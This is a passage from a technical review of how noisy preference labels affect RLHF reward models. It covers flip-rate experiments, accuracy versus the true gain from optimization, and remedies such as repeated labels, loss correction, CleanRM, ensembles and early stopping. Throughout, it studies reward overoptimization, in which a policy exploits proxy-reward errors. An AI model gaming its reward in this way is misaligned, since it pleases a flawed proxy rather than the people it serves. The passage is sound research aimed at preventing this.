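Wu then used each reward model to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% the choices were no better than random. Every proxy's own scores still rose with the number of answers, which Wu calls an "illusion of optimization". This rise would happen with any score, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of 8.

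Held-out accuracy can also miss errors that run through a whole dataset. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people discovered only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### From accuracy to the result of optimization

A small loss of accuracy can mean a large loss of true reward once a system selects the best of many answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, study this with the same normal model as before, in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent error. They compute the relation between accuracy and overoptimization numerically, but it has a simple exact form. If the proxy ranks a fraction x of random pairs wrongly, then

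share of the proxy gain that is real = cos²(180° × x)

The square root of this is the ratio of the chosen answer's true reward to the true reward that selecting by true reward would give.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of proxy gain that is real | True gain compared with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 63% | 16% | 40% |
| 55% | 2% | 16% |

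A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps nine tenths of its accuracy but loses about a third of the true gain. This removes much of the conflict between the two sets of results. The exact numbers apply only if accuracy is measured against the true reward, since mistakes in the test labels make a good reward model look less accurate than it is.

The normal model also assumes that errors are equally large everywhere. Test pairs usually contain ordinary answers, but optimization finds the few that the proxy scores highest. Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes on ordinary pairs and still differ greatly on these top-scoring answers.

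Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimizing against it. They made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by flipping different shares of about 105,000 training labels. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized the proxy and measured the resulting gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly. They ran the test with both best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO without a KL penalty.

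The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. An appendix gives 0.48 for PPO under what appears to be the same setting, so the estimates are rough. Accuracy was informative, but models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. Calibration error was nearly useless, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. The improvement that Shen and colleagues found with 30% flips is therefore weak evidence of what optimization would do.

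How well accuracy predicted the result depended on the test pairs, in a way that fits this explanation. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive on pairs that compared answers near the top of the gold ranking with answers in the middle. For best-of-N, which changes the outputs less, comparisons between middling and poor answers were more predictive. A developer who plans to optimize strongly should therefore test a reward model on pairs that include very good answers, even though annotators may find those hardest to judge.

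Proxies with the same accuracy can also overoptimize differently. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly fell as N increased in best-of-N sampling. When 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, although some of these proxies were about as accurate as those in the unflipped case. A gold model trained on flipped labels is an odd substitute for human intent, and all ten models began from the same base model. So the experiment is evidence that accuracy is an incomplete measure, but weaker evidence of how often accuracy would mislead a developer.

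### Flips that depend on length or difficulty

The kind of noise mattered a great deal when errors depended on a visible feature of the text. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports the accuracy of Pythia-2.8B, a language model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, after random flips and after flips that depended on answer length.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
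| Random flips | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Length-dependent flips | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels according to length removed almost all of the model's advantage over guessing, while flipping 40% at random removed about half. The length-dependent results don't fall steadily, so a difference of two or three points may be chance, but the difference at 10% is much larger. These results are accuracies, and an optimized model that had learned a preference about length could do worse than they suggest.

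Wu also compared flips on easy and hard pairs by reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences in one condition and the 30% with the smallest in the other. Reversing the hard pairs nearly destroyed the learned signal, while reversing the easy ones left it largely intact. In the smaller model, the preferred answer changed on 40% of pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

This seems to contradict Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found that errors on close pairs did no more harm than random flips. But their annotator only erred more often on close pairs, whereas Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which gives a model a consistent wrong pattern to learn. This difference doesn't explain why reversing the easy pairs did so much less harm, because those labels were just as consistently wrong. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model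 learns, but the experiment doesn't test this. The result also needs repeating with a separate gold model.

### Do simulated annotators need noise?

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted cheap simulated annotators that would lead researchers to the same conclusions as human ones, and asked whether those annotators had to be noisy. They began with GPT-4 and a single prompt. Its choices matched the majority choice of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%).

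A second version imitated human variability. It used 13 simulated annotators with different language models and prompts, and flipped 25% of their choices at random. Dubois and colleagues trained separate reward models on about 10,000 comparisons from humans, from this noisy pool and from the single GPT-4 annotator. They then optimized a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against each reward model, using PPO, best-of-N and a method that trains on best-of-N answers.

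With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 annotator did not. With the single annotator, choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people. Someone who relied on the single annotator would have concluded that optimization could safely go much further.

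To measure variability, the researchers compared each annotator's choices with a majority vote of three other draws. People differed from the majority 35% of the time, the noisy pool 43%, the pool without flips 26%, and the single GPT-4 annotator 10%. Overoptimization was strongest when the pool and the flips were combined, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone.

This is the most direct evidence that random noise can cause overoptimization, though noise isn't necessary for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with labels that always followed the gold model. A plausible explanation for both results is that the clean reward models in *AlpacaFarm* would also have failed under stronger optimization, and noise moved the peak into the range the experiment covered. By the earlier rule, 10,000 labels with 25% flipped are equivalent to about 2,500 clean labels, not far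 above the roughly 2,000 at which Gao, Schulman and Hilton's proxies began to learn much.

The noise also made the resulting model worse in the eyes of people.

| PPO training labels | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

Dubois and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff, because an annotator that imitates human variability is better for studying training methods, while a consistent one is better for producing a model to use. The seven-point difference between the pool and GPT-4 probably overstates the harm from human inconsistency, since the pool was more variable than people are. The difference also combines the effects of random flips and of using several annotators.

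### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly agree with the earlier curves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels and trained Qwen-3-1.7B with a standard reward model. These were its win rates:

| Flip rate | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.3% | 63.4% |
| 20% | 76.2% | 55.5% |
| 40% | 63.3% | 43.9% |

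The first 20 points of noise lowered the win rate by 5 to 8 points, and the next 20 lowered it by 12 to 13. The win rate fell faster as noise increased, as it did in the work of Gao, Alon and Metzler, though the acceleration was less sharp. Results on HH-RLHF were worse throughout, possibly because more of its original labels are wrong.

Lower noise rates can matter too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to the training data of proxies with 1.1 billion parameters, and gold reward fell for every algorithm tested. In the same project, people judged models trained with PPO without added noise. They found an improvement after 79 steps and a severe decline after 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. Overoptimization therefore doesn't result only from using one model to judge another.

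*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports only accuracy for a newer reward model. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones, equivalent to a flip rate of about 25%, lowered the model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy fell least on safety questions. Nobody optimized a language model against these reward models, so the result has the same limits as Shen and colleagues' result.

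Most of the models in these tests are small, some are old, and none is close to the size of the leading chat assistants. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) still uses Llama-2-7B, and randomly flips 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips random pairs and trains Gemma reward models with about 2 billion parameters.

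Larger models won't necessarily suffer less. The larger of Wu's two reward models kept its score differences at higher flip rates. But in the table from Shen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF than much smaller models did. Larger models may learn the general pattern from fewer correct labels, but they can also memorize more wrong ones, and which effect is larger may depend on how long training lasts.

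### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model gives each answer a single score, so one answer in each pair counts as better and a label preferring the other counts as a mistake, even when the scores are almost equal. A single score also can't represent different interpretations of "a good summary". Noise-injection experiments therefore test the effect of mistaken labels well, but they test indifference between answers poorly and don't test ambiguity at all. They also usually assign errors at random, whereas Pan and colleagues argue that real errors are more frequent on complex or ambiguous prompts.

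There is some evidence that conclusions from simulation carry over to people. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulation's ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human annotators, or 0.94 for the models they had trained themselves. This supports using simulated feedback to decide which of two training methods is better, but it doesn't show that 20% simulated noise reduces true reward as much as 20% human noise does.

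An experimenter could introduce some ambiguity by having two gold models with different priorities label the pairs, then scoring the results with only one of them. Scoring with one model reflects how a requester who wanted brevity, for example, would judge by that reading alone, even if the annotators had followed several. *AlpacaFarm* comes close to this design with its pool of 13 simulated annotators, but it used the whole pool for evaluation.

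## Reducing the gap when collecting labels and training

Most experiments on noisy labels flip them at random, so a remedy that succeeds there may do nothing about mistakes that labelers share or instructions they misread. Reward-model accuracy can also mislead. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes five small reward models trained on the same noiseless labels. The one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize under best-of-N sampling, while others with lower losses did, though the losses differed only slightly. A better test of a remedy is the true reward after optimization, or a gold reward that stands in for it, but many papers report only accuracy.

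### Clearer instructions

In the earlier summary example, only 40% of annotators understood that "a good summary" meant a brief one, and the brief summary won 42% of comparisons. If an added sentence about length raised that share to 80%, the brief summary would win

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of comparisons. The learned difference would go from 0.32 in the wrong direction to 1.05 in the right one. More labels under the old instruction would only measure the 42% more precisely.

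A small pilot can reveal ambiguity in the task before most of the labels are bought. The requester labels perhaps 50 pairs of responses, and a few annotators label the same pairs twice, some days apart. Annotators who repeat their own choices but disagree with the requester have probably understood the task differently. If a user's prompt is ambiguous, nobody can look up what the user meant, but the instructions can still specify what to prefer, such as a response that asks for clarification.

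### Ties and strength of preference

A tie option keeps the reward model from learning a false difference between equal answers, as in the robot experiments by Lee and colleagues. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" also records how much better one answer is.

Developers have mostly used graded preference scales in makeshift ways, choosing a number themselves for each strength of preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reviews these methods. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before computing the loss, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The developers of HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Others replaced the label with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

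The paper's own method learns from the data where one level ends and the next begins. Let s be the score difference r(A) − r(B), and let t be the threshold just above a given level. The probability that the annotator's answer is at or below that level is 1 / (1 + e^−(t − s)), and subtracting the value for the level below gives the probability of exactly that level. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, for example, the probabilities are:

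| Score difference | B much better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 11% | 32% | 50% |

Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the recorded levels as probable as possible. With symmetric thresholds, a tie label moves the two scores closer together. The method needs a penalty on large values because, once the model puts every training pair at the right level, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores and thresholds, much as a model can when it memorizes binary labels.

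The learned models predicted the strength of preference to within one level on about 85% of held-out pairs, and they were at least as accurate on benchmarks as the makeshift methods. However, "within one level" is a lenient standard on a short scale, and nobody optimized a language model against these rewards. The method also assumes that all annotators mean the same thing by "much better".

Annotators might also choose a tie because they lack the knowledge to judge. A separate "can't judge" option would show which pairs need a specialist.

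### New pairs or repeated labels

If annotators err independently 20% of the time, a majority of three labels is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

This nearly halves the error rate but triples the cost. By the earlier rule, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² clean labels, so spending the same money on labeling new pairs yields more information.

| Purchase | Labels | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
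|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs, one label each | 3 | 20% | 1.08 |
| One pair, majority of three | 3 | 10.4% | 0.63 |
| One pair, third label only if the first two disagree | 2.3 on average | 10.4% | 0.63 |

New pairs also cover more kinds of answer, which matters because optimization may reach answers unlike any in the data. But if producing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, the money is better spent on collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority. If the third label is collected only when the first two disagree, that threshold falls to about 0.8. A pair that needs a specialist to write the prompt could easily cost that much.

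Repeated labels are also worth buying for test sets, where wrong labels make a good reward model look bad. If a reward model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the annotators', it will agree with only 68% of labels when 20% of them are wrong. It will agree with 74% of the majority votes if each vote combines three such labels.

Developers should keep the individual votes. In this example, three annotators who all agree are wrong only 1.5% of the time, while a 2–1 majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single label. Giving both results the same weight wastes much of the money spent on the extra labels.

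Majority voting can't correct a misreading that labelers share. In the summary example, 58% of labels favour the thorough summary, and the majority vote of three labels favours it 62% of the time.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

If annotators' error rates differ and are known, the best way to combine their independent votes is to weight each vote by ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the annotator's error rate. An annotator who errs 5% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who errs 30% of the time gets 0.85, so one annotator of the first kind outvotes two of the second. A simple majority of these three annotators would be wrong 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the weighted vote.

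The safest way for developers to estimate the error rates is to check labels against trusted answers, though 100 trusted answers would still leave a margin of about nine percentage points around a 30% error rate. Showing people the same pair twice identifies only those who click at random.

Agreement with other annotators is easier to measure but can be seriously misleading. In the summary example, annotators who understood the request for brevity would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 44% of the time, compared with 56% for those who misunderstood it. Weighting annotators by agreement would therefore discount the votes of those who understood the request, or even reverse them.

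### Label smoothing and loss correction

*Label smoothing* replaces a label that counts fully for the chosen answer with one that counts slightly for the rejected answer too:

loss = −(1 − α) ln P(chosen) − α ln P(rejected)

P(chosen) is the reward model's probability for the recorded choice, P(rejected) is one minus that, and α is a small number the developer picks. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when P(chosen) is 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. A larger difference increases the loss. This limits how strongly the reward model can fit a wrong label, but it limits the fit to correct labels equally.

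In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found label smoothing useful even on pairs with strong and apparently correct preferences. When they trained a reward model on the 10% of HH-RLHF pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell quickly to zero and the validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Label smoothing prevented this and improved accuracy.

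Label smoothing adds to the compression of reward differences that flipped labels cause. With many labels per pair, it has the same effect on average as flipping a further share α of the labels. A true reward difference of 2 is learned as 0.99 when 20% of labels are flipped, and as 0.56 if the developer also smooths with α = 0.2.

A *corrected loss* works in the opposite direction. The aim is to choose a loss for each recorded label so that its average over possible flips equals the loss on the label before flipping. Write L(A) and L(B) for the ordinary losses on labels for A and B, and C(A) and C(B) for the corrected ones. With a flip rate e, the requirement is

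(1 − e) C(A) + e C(B) = L(A)

e C(A) + (1 − e) C(B) = L(B)

and the solution for a recorded label of A is

C(A) = [(1 − e) L(A) − e L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

with the same formula for B after exchanging the letters. Pan and colleagues give a more general version in which the two directions of error can have different rates.

For example, if the flip rate is 20% and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.73, the ordinary losses are 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the label was A before any flip, it is recorded as A 80% of the time and as B 20% of the time. The average corrected loss is then 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a label of A.

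The corrected loss has the same form as label smoothing with a negative α, here −1/3, so it removes the limit that smoothing places on the score difference. On a pair with a single label, the corrected loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so a flexible model can lower its loss even further by memorizing labels. The correction also doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels. It works best with many similar comparisons and a model that can't fit each one separately. The simple movie-review test of corrected DPO met those conditions better than most preference datasets do.

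Overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. If the true rate is 20% and the true score difference is 2, a developer who assumes a rate of 10% would learn a difference of 1.30. Assuming 30% would imply that more than 100% of annotators prefer the better answer, which no finite score difference can fit.

When the flip rate is the same for every prompt, many developers could skip the correction and lower the KL penalty instead. Correction is more useful when the flip rate varies between prompts.

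### Estimating flip rates from a trusted set

Xu and colleagues use features such as length to estimate the chance that each pair's label is flipped, without using trusted labels. Pan and colleagues object that this chance generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone, because the same labels could come from a clear preference with many flips or a weak preference with few. Their method, CleanRM, uses a small set of trusted labels to distinguish the two cases.

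CleanRM works on single answers marked good or bad. For each answer, a small network estimates two rates: the chance that a good answer was recorded as bad, and the chance that a bad one was recorded as good. Call these m and n. The method then converts each recorded label (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (recorded label − n) / (1 − m − n)

With m = 0.3 and n = 0.1, a recorded "good" becomes 1.5 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.17. These values average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones.

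Next, the method uses optimal transport to match the noisy samples to the trusted ones with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two samples is the difference in their labels plus the distance between the language model's representations of their texts. Training adjusts the estimated rates to reduce the total mismatch, so that similar texts end up with similar labels in both sets. The reward model then trains on the corrected loss, using the rates estimated for each answer.

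Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels in three public datasets as the trusted set and corrupted the rest. The flip rates depended on another reward model's predictions. The table gives R², the share of variation in uncorrupted test labels that each model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
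|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, which uses trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the flip rate vary accounted for most of the improvement over using a single rate. SelectiveRM did nearly as well as TrainRef without any trusted labels, so a trusted set is useful only with a method that uses it well. CleanRM had the best R² and squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had lower average absolute errors. On UltraFeedback, performance levelled off with about 60% of the trusted set, which is 3% of the training data.

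The researchers also used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter language models against reward models learned from PKU-SafeRLHF. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Qwen model's safety score was 0.665 without correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. The Llama model's scores were 0.522, 0.667 and 0.696. Few papers on label correction report results after optimization, as this one does. The results don't show whether the safer models also refused more harmless requests. They also don't show how much of the loss from noise the method recovered, because the comparison lacks a model trained on uncorrupted labels.

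The simulated flips suit a method that predicts flip rates from the text. The "trusted" labels were the original ones, so any bias in them would be treated as correct. Pan and colleagues leave extending the method to pairs of answers for future work.

### Relabelling suspicious pairs

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on all the data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, averaged the difference across the ten models, and called this the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen answer refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one complied, and 0.003 for two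 near-identical questions about a running routine.

To check the method, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 lowest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

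A developer can decide whether to reverse or drop flagged labels by having experts check a sample of them. Suppose that 25% of all labels are wrong, and a tool flags 20% of all labels, 70% of which are wrong. Reversing every flagged label lowers the noise rate to 17% and, by the earlier rule, raises the value of an average label from 0.25 to 0.44 clean labels. Dropping the flagged labels lowers the noise rate to 14% but also shrinks the dataset, so the value per original label is 0.42. If only half of the flagged labels were wrong, reversing them would leave the noise rate at 25%, while dropping them would still raise the value to 0.31.

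Wang and colleagues then optimized a language model with PPO and no KL penalty. KL divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, but steadily with reward models trained on data in which they had reversed or smoothed suspicious labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting language models clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary requests for help. Some of the reward models also had an added margin, but the margin alone did not make training stable.

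GPT-4 both checked the labels and judged the results, so the experiment can't reveal mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the reward models. Ten models trained on the same labels will also share any habit that most annotators had. If annotators usually favour longer answers, the models will flag the labels of the few who correctly chose a short one. HH-RLHF combines two sets of instructions, so a model that has learned mainly to avoid harm can flag a label that correctly follows the helpfulness instructions. This might help explain why the gains were larger on harmful prompts, though the researchers attribute the difference to noisier labels on those prompts and possible conflicts between the two goals.

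### Dropping close pairs

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a filter that keeps only answer pairs on which a reward model is confident. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, so a threshold of 0.8 drops every pair with a score difference below 1.39. They didn't replace the dropped pairs.

The filter did not help with random flips, because close and distant pairs are equally likely to have wrong labels. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, where errors occur mostly in close pairs, a threshold of 0.8 raised the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks, even though it removed more than half of the data. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much data and made results worse.

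The filter used the gold model's confidence, but real developers have no gold model. A filter based on a proxy trained on the noisy labels would be less accurate. Filtering also helped under stochastic noise, which needs explaining because those errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and should average out. The remaining pairs had more consistent labels, so DPO may have moved the model further from its starting point with the same penalty weight. Comparing the models trained with and without filtering at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain came from better information.

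In practice, strength-of-preference labels could replace the gold model's confidence. But some pairs of responses look close in quality only because annotators missed a falsehood, and if those pairs are dropped, the reward model can't learn to detect it.

### Stronger regularization

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried increasing the KL penalty in DPO and the amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorization. Neither protected against noise. The stronger penalty sometimes lowered the win rate, as with random flips in summarization, and more dropout clearly did harm.

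If compression was the main problem, that would explain why the KL penalty failed. With a 30% flip rate and unlimited labels, the earlier DPO formula gives the better of two answers a share of 84% at a penalty weight of 0.5, but only 70% at a weight of 1. A stronger penalty should help only when the model would otherwise go past the peak in true reward, and these models may never have reached that peak.

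### Several reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested whether combining several reward models can offset their individual errors. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments reversed 25% of the labels. They trained five proxy reward models on identical data, with different random starting values and data orders, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

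For example, suppose the five scores for answer A are all close to 2, and those for answer B are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. B ranks higher by mean score, 2.4 to about 2, but A ranks higher by lowest score, about 2 to 1. A also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because that lowers B's score to about −1.5 and barely changes A's.

In tests with 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-N up to N = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with 25% label noise. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty prevented overoptimization in both cases, while using the mean prevented it only with clean labels. The ensembles were still better in a further test at 35% noise.

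The improvement looks smaller as a win rate. In best-of-N with 25% noise, the variance penalty beat single proxies on 58.2% of prompts, and the plain mean beat them on 57.8%. Most of the final gain in best-of-N may therefore have come from averaging, and little from the caution built into the other two methods. The difference was clearer under PPO with the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, where the win rate was 63.1% for the variance penalty and 56.2% for the mean.

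With PPO, the cautious ensembles still overoptimized when there was no KL penalty, though less than a single proxy did. A penalty weight of 0.01 prevented this without noticeably reducing gold reward. The single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced gold reward considerably.

The study adds to the evidence from *AlpacaFarm* that random noise makes overoptimization appear sooner. The researchers found overoptimization hard to observe with clean labels and their largest N, so they used 25% noise to show it.

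An ensemble reduces only the errors that its members don't share. In the earlier normal model with an error variance of 1, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 100 has a true reward of 1.77. Averaging five proxies raises this to 2.29 if their errors are independent and to 1.98 if half of the error variance is shared, but leaves it at 1.77 if the errors are identical. All five proxies learn from the same labels, so if the annotators preferred longer answers, all five will score longer answers higher.

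### Staying near the reward model's training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tries to keep optimization away from answers that the reward model can't score reliably. The researchers add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers the reward model was trained on. If the optimized model picks a token to which this output gives a probability below about one in 10,000, training assigns it a very low value. Values for other tokens are unaffected.

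The idea has some direct support. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving answers with only plausible tokens, but on 58% to 62% of those involving answers with at least one implausible token. Such answers also became more common during training.

With clean labels, gold reward kept rising under this method at three proxy sizes, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four proxies, overoptimized. In the test with 15% label noise described earlier, gold reward fell under all the methods but stayed higher under this one. The paper reports the noisy result only as curves for one noise rate and one proxy size, which shows little about how the advantage changes with noise.

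In another test, GPT-4o imitated human evaluators. After 158 steps, the new method's answers beat the starting model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the lowest-score ensemble and 46.8% for ordinary PPO. The decline under ordinary PPO described earlier comes from this test, so it reflects GPT-4o's judgement rather than people's.

The method addresses errors that arise because answers are unfamiliar, but not wrong labels on familiar answers. The researchers assume a well-trained reward model. If annotators often preferred a fluent falsehood in the training data, its tokens are plausible and training can keep rewarding it.

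### Early stopping

Stopping early can help both when training the reward model, before it memorizes many wrong labels, and when optimizing against it. Choosing when to stop is difficult. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models' accuracy on the original validation labels rose until about 4,500 steps and exceeded that of the denoised models, but their accuracy on labels from GPT-4 fluctuated a lot. Validation labels from the annotators who labeled the training data contain the same kinds of error, so choosing when to stop requires trusted labels.

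The proxy reward also doesn't reliably show how the gold reward is changing during optimization. In the behaviour-supported study, one method held the proxy reward near a limit that the researchers had chosen from earlier runs, yet the gold reward continued to change. The logarithmic rule for the KL budget can only adjust a peak already found using trusted judgements of the optimized model.

Those judgements need a large sample. The 95% margin of error around a 50% win rate is about seven percentage points with 200 comparisons and about three with 1,000. In the GPT-4o test, ordinary PPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 50.8% after 79 steps to 46.8% after 158. The published percentages seem to come from 252 comparisons and, if so, that drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

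The ensemble study found stable gold reward over 10,000 PPO steps and concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. That conclusion is too strong, because the other study found overoptimization with ensembles of four. Checking saved versions of the model can catch overoptimization and takes few resources compared with training.

### Choosing a remedy

1. Relabel a random sample with experts or the people who set the task, and show the original annotators some pairs twice.
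2. If annotators contradict themselves, offer ties and a "can't judge" option. Treat what remains as random error by buying new pairs, or repeated labels where pairs are expensive, and correct the loss if flip rates differ between groups of prompts.
3. If annotators are consistent but contradict one another, rewrite the instructions or decide whose preferences the model should follow. Don't take a majority vote until that is settled.
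4. If annotators agree with one another but not with the experts, spend the money on trusted labels for the kinds of pair they get wrong. A single flip rate won't help, just as it didn't help with wrong answer keys in mathematics.
5. Optimize with and without the remedy at several strengths, using a cautious ensemble and a small KL penalty if the budget allows. Compare the results at equal KL divergence on prompts that the remedy never touched.

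A remedy can also hide noise without removing it. The clearest sign is a rise in accuracy that disappears when the model is tested on a random sample of pairs. If a reward model is right on 90% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, its accuracy is 72.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Dropping the hard pairs from the test set raises this to 90% without changing the model.

Another sign is that the discarded or reversed labels come mostly from certain topics, languages or annotators. If a filter removes 10% of labels overall but 60% of those on medical questions, the reward model will have far fewer medical labels to learn from, and optimization may exploit its errors there. If the removed labels come mostly from a few consistent annotators, the filter has probably removed a minority's interpretation of the task. Experts should check some of these labels before anyone deletes them.

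Agreement between the cleaned labels and the model that cleaned them is not evidence that the cleaning worked, since the cleaning guarantees that agreement. Greater confidence from the reward model on pairs that still divide people is also a bad sign. In the summary example, training on majority votes would increase the model's confidence in this way, and the dataset would not record that 42% of the individual labels favoured the right summary.
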